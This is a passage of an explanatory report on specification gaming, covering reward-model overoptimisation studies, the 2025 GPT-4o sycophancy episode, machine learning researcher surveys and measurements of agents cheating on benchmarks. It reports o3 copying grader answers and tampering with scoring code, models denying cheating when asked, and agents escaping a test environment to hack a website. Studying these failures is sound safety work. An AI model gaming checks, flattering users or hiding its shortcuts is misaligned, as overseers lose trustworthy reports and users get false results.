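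The problem was subtler in the language experiments, where Ziegler and colleagues collected 60,000 human judgements of summaries and got what they called "smart copiers". The trained model copied whole sentences from the source 71 percent of the time for Reddit posts and 98 percent for news articles, and mainly learned to skip introductory remarks. Labellers preferred its output to human-written summaries in 96 percent of comparisons for the posts and 84 percent for the articles, though they liked the first three sentences of the source even better.

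The copying may have a harmless explanation. The researchers told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but gave no instructions about copying, and a copied sentence is usually true. They checked 30 of the trained models' summaries from each source and found 26 and 29 accurate, compared with 6 of 30 for the untrained model in both cases. But accuracy doesn't explain why labellers preferred copies to good human summaries. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labellers had checked mainly for copying, because it is a quick way to confirm that a summary is accurate. They wrote that their models had an incentive to exploit quirks of the labelling process.

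Summaries are also hard to judge. When two of the researchers independently picked the best of four summaries, they agreed only about 60 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent by chance.

Collecting human judgements throughout training, the remedy that had worked in Atari, was awkward to use with language. It gave better summaries, but it made the software more complicated, and careless labellers could influence the reward model before anyone caught them. Ziegler and colleagues therefore recommended working in batches, in which the team collects judgements, trains the reward model, freezes it, and trains the language model against it before collecting a new batch. The Atari agents had found their loopholes while optimising against a frozen reward model in the same way. Smaller batches and the penalty for drift limit how far the language model can exploit the reward model's errors.

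### How much the method's builders claimed

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), a DeepMind research agenda, contained the boldest statement of this expectation. Hand-written objectives create many kinds of bad incentive, such as to resist being switched off or to cheat when nobody is watching. The researchers argued that these problems "should disappear" if a reward model could learn what the user intends, and they meant the method to be a "one-stop solution" for the whole class.

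The argument in "Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling" depends on an openly stated assumption that a system can learn a user's intentions "to a sufficiently high accuracy". The paper considers this plausible because most people manage to learn what others want, and because neural networks had learned other concepts that nobody can define precisely, such as the visual difference between cats and dogs. It also argues that a correct reward function must exist, since one could, for instance, reward the agent only if everything it has done so far is acceptable. This doesn't show that a network could learn such a function from a practical number of judgements, which the paper lists as an open problem.

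They were similarly careful about gaming. They thought that a better reward model could solve it in principle, but whether this would work in practice was "arguably one of the biggest open questions" and possibly the method's greatest weakness. They also warned that success was not guaranteed and that nobody should read the agenda as a plan that would achieve alignment.

Before 2020, the researchers who developed training from human feedback treated the end of gaming as a goal that depended on an unproven assumption. Where they claimed to have prevented gaming, as in Atari, they limited the claim to the tasks they had tested and to training with continuing feedback. They expected gaming to shrink as reward models improved, and researchers have since been able to measure how far this holds. Their papers don't contain the confident forecast that human feedback would solve the problem, which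 critics sometimes say later events refuted.

### Why optimising against a learned reward reopens the gap

The assumption leaves unclear what accuracy counts as "sufficiently high". A reward model that ranks 95 percent of ordinary answers correctly may be accurate enough to choose the better of two answers but not to train a system on millions of attempts. Training favors whatever scores highest, and the highest-scoring answers include the ones the reward model overrates most.

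Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the simplest version. Suppose the reward model's score for an answer equals its true quality plus random error, where quality and error are independent, follow a bell curve and average zero. Then an answer with a given score has an expected true quality of

score × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error)),

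where Var is the variance, a measure of spread. If quality and error vary equally, an answer that scores 2 is really worth 1 on average. Picking the best score picks partly for quality and partly for luck.

In this simple model, a higher score always means higher expected quality, so optimisation does no harm, though it improves quality less than the score suggests. When Gao and colleagues ran the experiment, however, true quality rose and then fell. They concluded that the errors must be distributed differently from what the model assumes, or that some other process was also at work. For example, the reward model might badly overrate some answers unlike those it was trained on, which a strong search would find but a weak one would rarely produce.

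### The rise and fall of the true score

Gao and colleagues could not afford to collect enough human judgements to trace this curve, so they used a large reward model, which they called the gold model, in place of human judges. It had 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of these labels to train smaller reward models, called proxies. They then optimised GPT-3 language models against a proxy and tracked the scores the gold model gave their answers.

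They measured optimisation by how far the language model's answers had moved from its original ones. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, which is zero when the two versions give every answer the same probability. With d = √KL, the gold score followed

R(d) = d(α − βd)

when the optimiser generated n answers and kept the one that the proxy liked best. For reinforcement learning, the formula was d(α − β log d). In both, α measures the early benefit of optimisation and β how quickly it wears off. The values depend on the size of the proxy and the amount of data behind it.

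For the method that keeps the best of n answers, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. The table uses made-up coefficients, α = 1 and β = 0.25, to show the shape of the curve.

| Answers generated per question (n) | Distance (d) | True score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

A developer who looked only at the proxy would see it rise all the way down the table, but with these numbers the best stopping point is about 150 answers. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested it up to n = 60,000, where it still held.

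Larger proxies and more data both gave better gold scores and less overoptimisation, as proponents of the feedback view would expect. The size of the language model made little difference to how much it gamed a fixed reward model. Models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their best gold scores at almost the same distance, with nearly identical gaps between proxy and gold scores. Gao and colleagues had expected the larger model to overoptimise faster. The experiment compared only two sizes, however, and the models date from 2022.

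Some newer methods skip the reward model and train the language model directly on people's comparisons, but this does not avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same formula fits these methods well, with GPT-4's verdicts standing in for the true score. A well-known exploit in language models is to write longer answers, which judges tend to like. Adding a length correction to the objective did not relieve overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

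### What more data buys

If more data reduces overoptimisation, perhaps enough data would end it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how fast the improvement comes. They proved an upper limit on the average gain in true quality over the starting model:

gain ≤ σ √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

Here σ is the spread in quality among possible answers, K is the amount of optimisation measured by KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of answers that are relevant to a question. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. With little optimisation, the gain grows with √K, as Gao and colleagues had found. Once K passes the logarithm of the amount of data, further optimisation can't raise the limit and risks exploiting the reward model's errors.

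A logarithm grows very slowly. Ignoring p and the small constants, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the limit by about 41 percent, and going from a million to a billion raises it by another 22 percent.

The proof assumes that the quality of each answer is independent of all the others, so comparing two answers gives no information about a third. Real reward models do generalise from one answer to another, so they could do much better. Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter reward model standing in for the humans, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The square root of the logarithm still fitted, accounting for 97 to 99 percent of the variation. Richer data therefore lets developers safely apply more optimisation, but there is still a point beyond which optimisation does harm.

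These experiments also leave out the gap between what people approve of and what they want. In all of them, the model that stands in for the humans is right by definition, so they measure only how far a reward model departs from that model's judgements. The hand that fooled its evaluators and the labellers who liked copied sentences are examples of the gap between approval and what people want. More of the same judgements would not close it, because even a perfect reward model would reproduce the labellers' mistakes.

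### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Sycophancy is the most familiar example of this second gap in language models. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* uses the term for models that single-mindedly pursue human approval, often through flattery or agreement, instead of improving their answers.

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users. More seriously, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI had recognised a problem. It changed the model's system prompt that night and on Monday began returning users to the previous version, which took about a day.

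OpenAI trains such models on several reward signals at once, covering qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. That data is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users also tend to reward agreement. Each change in the update had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

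Before release, the update had done well in OpenAI's automatic evaluations and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation that measured sycophancy, and it released the update because the trial users had liked the model. Such trials judge a model partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and by which of two answers users prefer. OpenAI was therefore testing the update with much the same kind of approval that it had used in training, so an answer that won approval by flattery would do well in both training and testing.

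This case counts against the feedback view, because the extra human data made the gaming worse. It fits LeCun's expectation better, since people noticed the fault within days, and OpenAI reversed the change and promised to treat such behaviour as a reason to block future releases. But the reversal removed only one update, and the pressure that produced the behaviour remains as long as user approval is among the rewards. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it would give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction, which is probably a better proxy than an immediate thumbs-up but is still a proxy.

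### Reward models in 2026

Reward models have improved since 2022, and a more recent test indicates how easily they still mistake a gamed answer for a good one. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,203 pairs of answers, each with one sound answer and one gamed one. For the 784 pairs on law, policy and compliance, two New York attorneys drafted or revised the questions and sound answers. A language model then rewrote each sound answer, keeping its length and structure but adding one flaw, such as invented authority, missing steps in the reasoning, or agreement with the user where a caveat was due. Law students reviewed the results. The remaining pairs came from an existing general benchmark.

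Liu and colleagues tested eight openly available reward models on 967 of the pairs. The models preferred the sound answer in 68 to 84 percent of them, where chance would give 50 percent. On the pairs with sycophantic flaws, the range was 63 to 86 percent. Results varied widely by type of flaw. Six of the eight models were right every time on one kind of broken reasoning, but when the flaw was the removal of appropriate hedges, one model failed to prefer the careful answer in 79 percent of pairs. Training a chatbot against that model would tend to make it sound more certain than it should.

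Size helped somewhat within the InternLM2 family, where the model with 1.8 billion parameters was right 70 percent of the time and the one with 20 billion was right 80 percent. But models from another developer with 3 and 8 billion parameters beat the 20-billion-parameter model.

These pairs are deliberately difficult, so the error rate on ordinary answers should be lower, and leading companies may have better private reward models. But the benchmark uses fixed answers that nobody optimised against the reward model being tested. Training a language model against a particular reward model would favour answers with flaws that the reward model misses.

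Liu and colleagues also tried to repair the reward models, which score an answer by a weighted sum of internal features. For the three or four professional categories in which each model did worst, they took cases where the model had preferred a gamed answer to a sound one, compared the features of the two answers, and removed from the weights the part that favoured the gamed one. The rate of correct preferences in those categories rose by an average of 21 percentage points, to between 79 and 92 percent. Adding examples of gaming to the training data gave a much smaller improvement.

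The repair took few resources and worked, which counts in favour of the feedback view. But between 8 and 21 percent of the targeted cases still went wrong, and scores on the other categories changed by less than 5 points, falling in some models. The researchers also needed examples of a pattern before they could remove it.

### What feedback did fix, and the form of the view that survives

Human feedback still made it possible to train systems on tasks for which nobody could write a good objective. OpenAI taught a simulated robot to do a backflip from about 900 human judgements, which took one person less than an hour. When its researchers spent two hours writing a reward function instead, the backflip was clumsier. On a set of standard simulated robot tasks, Christiano and colleagues used 700 human comparisons and nearly matched the results of training on the true reward.

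The gains in language were larger. With 5,000 comparisons, Ziegler and colleagues produced continuations that people preferred to the untrained model's in 86 to 88 percent of cases, depending on the style requested. They also ran the fairest test of the feedback view, a comparison with a written or automatic objective for the same task. For cheerful text, people preferred the model trained on human judgements to one trained on an automatic sentiment rating 77 percent of the time. The objective learned from people was still a proxy, but a much better one than the automatic rating.

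This kind of training is now standard. According to Aouad and colleagues, the late stages of language-model training typically involve a learned model of user preferences, explicit or implicit. Human feedback is probably also part of the reason that, as Barnett observed, language models seldom take instructions so literally that the result is disastrous.

The strong claim that enough feedback ends gaming turned out to be wrong. More data reduces overoptimisation slowly, and data on what people like can teach a model to flatter them. The evidence supports a narrower claim, that human feedback removes gaming raters can recognise, provided they keep judging new behaviour and developers limit how hard they optimise between rounds. In Pong, the Atari games and the simulated hand, continued feedback or a clearer picture solved the problem. The GPT-4o case also fits this claim, because the people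 giving the ratings enjoyed the behaviour that OpenAI wanted to avoid.

Leike and colleagues predicted that human raters would become the limit as tasks got harder. They proposed "recursive reward modeling", in which AI systems trained on easier tasks help people judge harder ones. For example, a person training a system to write novels might rely on other systems to summarise the plot, follow the characters and check the grammar. If these assistants miss some aspect of the novel, the novel-writing system may push that aspect in any direction, which is Russell's omitted-variable problem again. Leike and colleagues suggested having one assistant look for what another had missed, but they could not say whether mistakes would shrink or accumulate from one level to the next.

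## What working machine learning researchers expected

LeCun, Pinker and Mitchell are known in this debate because they argued with risk theorists, so they are a poor sample of the people who built the systems. Better evidence comes from a 2016 survey that asked several hundred published machine learning researchers about Russell's argument, and from a few engineers who wrote before 2020 about how their own systems had gone wrong and what they made of it.

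### The 2016 survey

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a survey of researchers who had published at NIPS or ICML in 2015, two of the main machine learning conferences. The team contacted 1,634 researchers, and 352 (21 percent) responded between 3 May and 28 June 2016. The invitation did not mention the survey's subject, to avoid attracting mainly people with strong views. Respondents had studied in similar regions to a sample of 399 non-respondents, but they had fewer citations and less time in the field, an average of 8.6 years against 11.1.

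One page of the survey quoted the core of Russell's 2014 comment, including the claim that an optimiser will often push unconstrained variables to extreme values. The questions that followed were whether the argument points at an important problem, how valuable it is to work on that problem today, and how hard the problem is compared with others in AI. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* repeated the questions with authors from the 2021 conferences, and 738 of them, or 17 percent, responded.

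| Question and answer | 2016 (%) | 2022 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| **Important?** Not a real problem | 11 | 4 |
| Not an important problem | 19 | 14 |
| Moderately important | 31 | 24 |
| Very important | 34 | 37 |
| Among the most important in the field | 5 | 21 |
| **Value of working on it now?** Much less than other problems | 22 | 10 |
| Less | 41 | 30 |
| The same | 28 | 33 |
| More | 7 | 19 |
| Much more | 1.4 | 8 |
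| **Difficulty?** Much easier than other problems | 7 | 5 |
| Easier | 19 | 9 |
| The same | 42 | 29 |
| Harder | 23 | 31 |
| Much harder | 10 | 26 |

In 2016, 70 percent of respondents thought the problem at least moderately important, but 36 percent thought it at least as valuable to work on as other problems. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) rounds these figures down to two thirds and a third.

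By 2022 the share who called the problem very important or among the most important had risen from 39 to 58 percent, and the share who thought it harder than other problems had risen from 33 to 57 percent. The 2022 survey closed on 3 August, months before the release of ChatGPT, so widespread use of chatbots can't explain the change. In October 2023 the team widened the survey to six venues and got 2,778 responses, a rate of 15 percent. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report that 54 percent put the problem in one of the top two categories of importance and 57 percent thought it harder or much harder than others, about the same as in 2022.

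Only the 2016 figures are evidence of what people expected before 2020. The later ones are useful mainly as a warning against assuming that researchers always held today's opinions. Someone who remembers the field as always having taken misspecified objectives seriously may be remembering opinions from 2022.

### What the survey could not measure

The 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI had no question about whether specification gaming would persist, or whether more capable agents would do it more often. The questions, which AI Impacts has published as *2016 ESPAI questions printout*, include when AI will fold laundry, win at poker and write a song that passes for Taylor Swift's.

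The quotation also combines Russell's point about variables omitted from an objective with his premise that capable systems will try to keep existing and acquire resources. A respondent who accepted only the point about objectives would have chosen the same answer as one who accepted the whole argument.

The answers put loose upper limits on how common some of the rival views were. Someone who agreed with Pinker that the disaster stories are self-refuting would probably have answered "not a real problem", as 11 percent did, or "not an important problem", as another 19 percent did. Someone who thought a few sensible safeguard terms would settle the matter would probably have called it easier than other problems, as 26 percent did. People who thought advanced AI was too distant to worry about could also have given these answers. But confident dismissal seems to have been a minority position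 even in 2016.

This survey result seems to conflict with *On the Ethics of Building AI in a Responsible Manner* (April 2020), which describes practitioners as "either oblivious to the AI-alignment problem" or apparently indifferent to it. Both accounts could be accurate, because someone who has never thought about a problem may still agree that it matters after reading a well-written paragraph about it. Small changes in wording also changed the answers a great deal elsewhere in the survey. On average, respondents gave machines a 50 percent chance of outperforming people at every task within 45 years, but a 50 percent chance of being able to do every job only within 122 years, although the two questions are nearly the same. Conclusions that depend on whether the right figure for importance is 70 percent or 55 would therefore be unreliable.

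Scott Alexander, who disclosed that the survey's lead author was his girlfriend, wrote on his blog Slate Star Codex that he found the combination of answers strange. If misaligned goals might make AI hostile, he asked, shouldn't that automatically be a high priority? He suggested that researchers had accepted the argument without feeling its force, much as people agree that the poor need food more than they themselves need luxuries, but buy the luxuries anyway.

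A respondent could consistently call the problem "moderately important" and "less valuable to work on now". That person may have thought that machines pursue the objectives they are given rather than what their designers want, that this causes endless problems, and that engineers will keep handling these as they do other engineering problems. The median respondent in 2016 gave a 5 percent probability to an "extremely bad" long-run outcome of human-level AI, such as extinction, so the typical respondent was probably closer to this view than to that of AI risk theorists.

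A 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues listed eleven traits and asked machine learning researchers how likely it was that at least some leading AI systems in 2043 would have each one. Eighty-two percent thought it likely or very likely that some would "find unexpected ways to achieve goals", while "take actions to attain power" was the only trait to which the median respondent gave less than an even chance. An unexpected way to achieve a goal can be a brilliant move in Go as well as a cheat, so the 82 percent figure overstates agreement about specification gaming. Still, respondents rated surprising behaviour as more likely than the pursuit of power, although theories of AI risk link the two.

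### "Blindingly obvious"

Alex Irpan, who worked on robotics at Google Brain, wrote in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet* (2018) that OpenAI's post about the circling boat had annoyed him when it came out. He thought its point, that reinforcement learning does strange things when the reward is wrong, was "blindingly obvious". He came to appreciate the post only when he looked for a video to illustrate the problem himself and found none better.

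He added several stories from colleagues. In one, a colleague was training an agent to navigate a room, and the attempt ended without penalty if the agent left the permitted area. Because negative rewards were plentiful and positive ones hard to reach, the agent learned to leave at once. With made-up numbers, if an agent that stays loses 0.5 a step for 100 steps and finds a goal worth 10 one time in ten, its expected reward is −50 + 1 = −49. Leaving on the first step gives about 0, so the algorithm correctly learns to leave.

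Another researcher wanted a simulated robot hand to pick up a hammer and drive in a nail, and rewarded it for how far the nail went in. The robot punched the nail in with its own limbs. The researcher added a reward for picking up the hammer, and the robot picked it up and threw it at the nail. Irpan acknowledged that he had heard these stories second-hand, but he found none of them implausible.

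His most relevant case involves language. In 2017, researchers at the software company Salesforce trained a program to summarise news articles by optimising ROUGE, an automatic score based on how much a summary's wording overlaps with that of a human-written summary. The program got the highest ROUGE score of the models they compared, but it produced strings of fragments, some only a word or two long, and the researchers chose a different model. A practitioner who knew of this published result would not have needed a theory about superintelligence to expect that later language systems might also game automatic graders.

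Irpan concluded from these cases that reinforcement learning needs a reward that captures exactly what the designer wants, and that each shaping reward adds a chance of optimising the wrong thing. He recommended problems with a clean reward that can't be gamed, such as a two-player game scored +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. He accepted that designers sometimes had to adjust the reward until they got the right behaviour, but he called this an unfulfilling fight that had never taught him anything. He found it useful to imagine the algorithm as a demon that deliberately misreads the reward and looks for the laziest solution.

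He was also sick of hearing about paperclip optimisers, the risk theorists' standard example of a superintelligence that turns everything into paperclips. He wrote that people did not need to speculate that far when present-day examples "happen all the time". He was objecting to the way people told the story, and did not argue that a far more capable system would be safe or make any forecast about one.

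Two other remarks make it harder to read him as predicting that gaming would persist. He called reward hacking "the exception", though there were enough examples of it to fill an essay. Much more often, an agent settled on a poor strategy because it stopped exploring too early, like the simulated two-legged robot that learned to move forward while lying on its back. This suggests that gaming might become more visible as algorithms improve, because an agent that stops exploring early never reaches the loophole. But better exploration would also lead agents to more of the intended solutions, so it's unclear which effect would be larger.

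Irpan also hoped that learned rewards might replace hand-written ones, and cited experiments with human preferences by Christiano and colleagues. About two years later Chen Tessler, a researcher at the Technion in Israel, replied with *Deep Reinforcement Learning Works*, which argued that the field had since tackled most of the problems Irpan raised and listed methods that learn from preferences when no reward function is available. Neither wrote that such methods would end gaming. But some practitioners evidently shared the hopes behind the feedback view, and the field had no single expectation.

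### Collections of surprises

Irpan's stories came mostly from deep reinforcement learning, but researchers in an older field, digital evolution, had many like them. In digital evolution, programs or simulated creatures reproduce with random changes, and the computer keeps those that score best on a fitness measure. In March 2018 Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and dozens of colleagues published a collection of anecdotes from the field. In one, from the 1990s, Karl Sims rewarded simulated creatures for speed, hoping they would evolve to walk. Some evolved into tall, rigid towers that gained speed by falling over.

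In another of the collection's cases, the computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to study digital organisms that could not evolve to reproduce faster. After each mutation, he measured the organism's reproduction rate in a separate test environment and removed the organism if the rate had gone up. This appeared to work until the population began reproducing faster. The surviving organisms had evolved to stop reproducing when they received inputs that appeared only in the test environment. Ofria then gave the test environment the same random inputs as the real one. The organisms evolved to do the tasks that sped up their reproduction only some of the time, so some of them passed each test. He finally succeeded by tracking reproduction rates along each line of descent in the real environment and removing any organism that reproduced faster than its ancestors.

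An organism that speeds up half the time has a 50 percent chance of passing the test, and once it passes it outbreeds those that never speed up, so a test that catches half of such organisms at birth still fails. The organisms had no plan and did not know they were being tested. Random variation and a biased filter were enough to produce behaviour that looked good under inspection and differed elsewhere. When a system behaves better in tests than elsewhere, the cause could therefore be strategic deception, as in Bostrom's treacherous turn, or this much simpler process. The third repair held, which is some evidence for the fixable-fault view, since that view predicts that an engineer who keeps trying will eventually fix the problem.

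Lehman and colleagues reported that researchers in their field usually treated specification gaming as an obstacle. These researchers fixed the bug, changed the experiment and published the result they had originally wanted, and the stories survived mostly by word of mouth. This is what one would expect of people who regard gaming as a nuisance, and it means that the published record before 2018 probably understates how often gaming happened.

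In April 2018 Victoria Krakovna, a safety researcher at DeepMind, posted a master list of specification gaming examples that had been scattered across several earlier lists, and invited others to add to it. The roughly 60 cases that she and her colleagues cited in 2020 came from this list. It covers evolved creatures, game-playing agents and robots, so it is good evidence that specification gaming recurs across kinds of system, but like any list of incidents, it does not show how often the problem occurs.

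Krakovna and Irpan used similar examples of specification gaming but disagreed about what they meant. Krakovna compiled her list as a resource for AI safety, while Irpan told his stories partly because he was tired of talk about misaligned superintelligence.

### Laws about measures, without any theory of AI

Social scientists had reached the same expectation decades earlier by watching people. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that any statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone tries to use it for control. A central bank may find that some measure of the money supply moves with inflation. If it then steers by that measure, banks and borrowers change their behavior, and the measure stops moving with inflation. Most people now know Goodhart's law from a later paraphrase, that a measure which becomes a target ceases to be a good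 measure.

In 1976 the American psychologist Donald Campbell proposed a similar law, which held that the more people use a quantitative indicator to make social decisions, the more it will attract corruption and distort whatever it is supposed to monitor. One of his examples was a programme in Texarkana that paid private contractors to teach struggling pupils, with the amount depending on the pupils' test scores. The contractors turned out to have been teaching the answers to questions on the final test, much as code can pass a sorting test by storing the five expected outputs instead of sorting the list.

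Both laws require a measure that only partly tracks what somebody wants, and a process that raises the measure and can choose among several ways of doing so. A reinforcement learning agent fits this description at least as well as a contractor does. Neither law depends on how intelligent the agent is, whether it has goals of its own, or whether it would mind being switched off. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues listed Goodhart's law among the causes of reward hacking.

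Campbell's version covers part of what risk theorists said about stronger systems, because in it the corruption grows with how much depends on the indicator. Someone who knew it could have predicted in 2018 that if companies trained language models intensively on automatic tests, the models would learn to pass the tests in ways nobody wanted. This is the same prediction that risk theorists now cite.

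The history of Goodhart's law among humans supports the forecast that gaming will recur much better than it supports the forecast that gaming will stay manageable. Schools went on teaching after Texarkana, and governments replace discredited measures all the time, but those cases involved people. Effort, conscience and the fear of disgrace limited how far the contractors would go, and they understood roughly what a school is for. A trained system has such limits only if training supplies them.

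### The chronic-problem view, and why it is the hardest rival to beat

Together, these sources suggest what this report calls the chronic-problem view. On this view, reward design is hard, systems will keep finding gaps between the measure and the purpose, and engineers will keep closing those gaps with some effort. Specification gaming would be somewhat like software bugs or tax avoidance, and it would not lead to catastrophe.

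No single writer set out this whole view before 2020. Irpan expressed the attitude and gave many of the examples of specification gaming, Lehman and colleagues described researchers quietly fixing it, and Goodhart and Campbell gave the general reason to expect more. These dated statements were testable, since a decade in which strong optimisers stopped exploiting imperfect rewards would have contradicted them. The claim that the problem stays manageable is weaker, because it rests largely on experience with failures that did little damage, and Irpan did not extend it to systems much more capable than those of 2018.

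The view that specification gaming is a chronic problem also overlaps with the view that it is a fixable fault, since people who held the first could agree with nearly everything LeCun wrote about correcting objectives. They would disagree with his comparison to jetliners, because they expected specification gaming to return in each new design, whereas jetliner wings stayed fixed once engineers had corrected them.

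Compared with Pinker's view, frequent gaming by language models would count in favor of risk theory. But someone who held the chronic-problem view would have made the same forecast for simpler reasons, while rejecting risk theory's conclusion.

How strongly gaming by capable language models supports risk theory depends on how plausible the chronic-problem view was in, say, 2018. Suppose such gaming had a 95 percent probability under both risk theory and the chronic-problem view, and a 10 percent probability under the understanding view. If the two rivals to risk theory were equally plausible, the probability of gaming if risk theory is false would be (0.95 + 0.10) / 2 = 0.525, so the evidence would favour risk theory by 0.95 / 0.525, or about 1.8 to one. If the chronic-problem view instead had nine tenths of the weight, the ratio would fall to about 1.1 to one.

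The 2016 survey doesn't show which division of credence is right, because it didn't ask respondents this question and a view's popularity is only a rough guide to how much credence it deserved. But the understanding view doesn't seem to have been common among the people who trained these systems. Many of them already knew that a badly chosen reward produces bad behaviour, and some found the point tedious.

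The chronic-problem view differs from risk theory in how serious each new failure is expected to be. When a simulated robot threw its hammer at the nail, the researcher saw it happen, nobody got hurt, and the only consequence was another round of training. The chronic-problem view holds only if failures remain about that noticeable, harmless and easy to correct once systems leave the simulator and the people checking their work can't easily tell whether it was done properly.

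## Gaming by language-model agents in 2025 and 2026

By 2025 developers were giving language models tools and running them as agents that write code, run it, read the results and try again. An automatic check often decides whether the work counts as finished, and the person who assigned it may never read it closely. Researchers have since measured how often these agents game the checks. Their figures range from 0 to more than 70 percent, and much of that spread comes from differences in method.

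### Old failures in a new kind of system

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes tests of OpenAI's o3 on software development and AI research tasks. METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI, had tried the tasks on people and agents to make the instructions clear and cheating difficult, but o3 still found shortcuts. When asked to write a fast program, it returned the correct answer that the grader had already computed. On other tasks it tampered with the comparison of its answer with the correct one, or with the program that awarded the score.

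On the HCAST task suite, o3 cheated in 0.7 percent of runs. On RE-Bench, a suite of AI research tasks, it cheated in 30.4 percent of runs, according to *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026). On one RE-Bench task, it cheated in every run. METR suggests that o3 may have cheated more on RE-Bench because it could read the whole scoring program, though those tasks may also have been harder, and they ran in different supporting software.

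Both figures may be too low. On RE-Bench, METR's staff started from suspiciously high scores and then read every run in the three affected groups of tasks, where they found many failed attempts to cheat. High scores don't reveal cheating on HCAST, because an honest solution can already earn the maximum, so people reviewed runs that another language model had flagged. When the staff tried both methods on the same runs of an older model, they found five cases in total, only two of which were caught by both methods.

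Some cases were hard to classify. In many runs of one task, o3 searched for stored answers that did not exist. METR counted this as reward hacking because training might have taught the habit, but conceded that it may not be cheating when there are no answers to find. Because the model receives no reward for its score on these tests, cheating on them is evidence of what its earlier training reinforced.

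The old failures also reappear when researchers give language models the old tests. In 2017 Jan Leike and colleagues at DeepMind published *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a set of small grid games. In some of them, the agent sees one reward while the researchers record a hidden one that reflects what they want. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, rewrote the games as text and had four language models play each one 100 times. In a boat race much like CoastRunners, GPT-5-mini settled into stepping back and forth over one rewarded square, and it continued even after writing in its reasoning that it had been oscillating. In a game about watering tomatoes, where the agent can distort its own view of the plants, the same model collected a visible reward of 13.3 and a hidden one of 3.4.

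Çağatan and Zhao didn't tell the models the aim of any game, so it is hard to say that the models defeated it. When they told one model to complete laps of the boat race, its hidden score rose from −9 to 22, where the best possible is about 45. GPT-5-mini's loop also scored poorly, earning about 9 of a possible 50 points, whereas the CoastRunners boat outscored human players. Çağatan and Zhao's training experiments come closer to gaming in the strict sense. They trained small open models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, directly on the visible reward, which rose while the hidden reward failed to improve. The models were competent enough to find a rewarding routine early, but stopped exploring before they found a safer one.

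In at least one case, the gaming had victims outside the test. According to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), agents that had broken out of a controlled test environment hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation.

### Whether the models knew

Unlike the boat in CoastRunners, which had no concept of a race, o3 could describe what its users wanted. After it produced the plan to return the grader's answer, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks it reliably answered that its shortcut was what the user wanted, so misunderstanding may explain some of the gaming but not all of it. The ten answers concern a single plan and came after o3 had written it, so they show that o3 could recognise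 the problem but not that it considered the user's wishes before it acted.

METR also tried instructing o3 to solve the task as intended, not to cheat, or not to reward hack, with 20 runs for each wording. The instructions made almost no difference, and o3 still planned to cheat in most runs. When the prompt presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 planned to cheat in 14 of 20 runs, although the prompt was contrived enough that o3 may not have believed it. METR pays its human testers for high scores but knows of only one who cheated in the way the models do, although a few have used easier methods available to them, such as starting the clock late.

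The wording of the task may be part of the problem. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, repeated an experiment in which GPT-6 Astra, a later OpenAI model, plays chess against strong software after being told that the test measures its ability. The model used a chess engine in all 20 attempts and never disclosed this in its final answer. When Hoang added a definition of "your own ability" as what the model could work out by its own thinking, it used no engine in five further attempts. Five attempts is a small sample, and the definition also hinted at what the tester would disapprove of. But GPT-6 Astra apparently acted on the intention once Hoang had stated it, which o3 mostly failed to do.

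In 2025, o3 described its shortcuts openly in its output, which made them easy to catch. Some later models are less open. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, and all five cheated. Most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

### A steep rise and a steep fall

Luo and colleagues at the data company Scale AI provide some evidence on whether gaming persists with scale. They took 3,810 runs in which an agent had passed a task, covering 29 pairings of a model with a benchmark, and checked whether the agent had earned the pass. A program scanned each run for warning signs, one language model judged it, and a second argued the other side. If the two disagreed, another model decided. A pass counted as a violation only if the record showed that the agent had found a specific way around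 the task, had knowingly used it, and that this mattered to the grade.

The largest changes came on SWE-Bench Pro, in which agents modify real software projects. In most violations there, the agent looked up the reference solution, which was accessible from the test environment.

| Model | Tasks passed | Tasks with a violation | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
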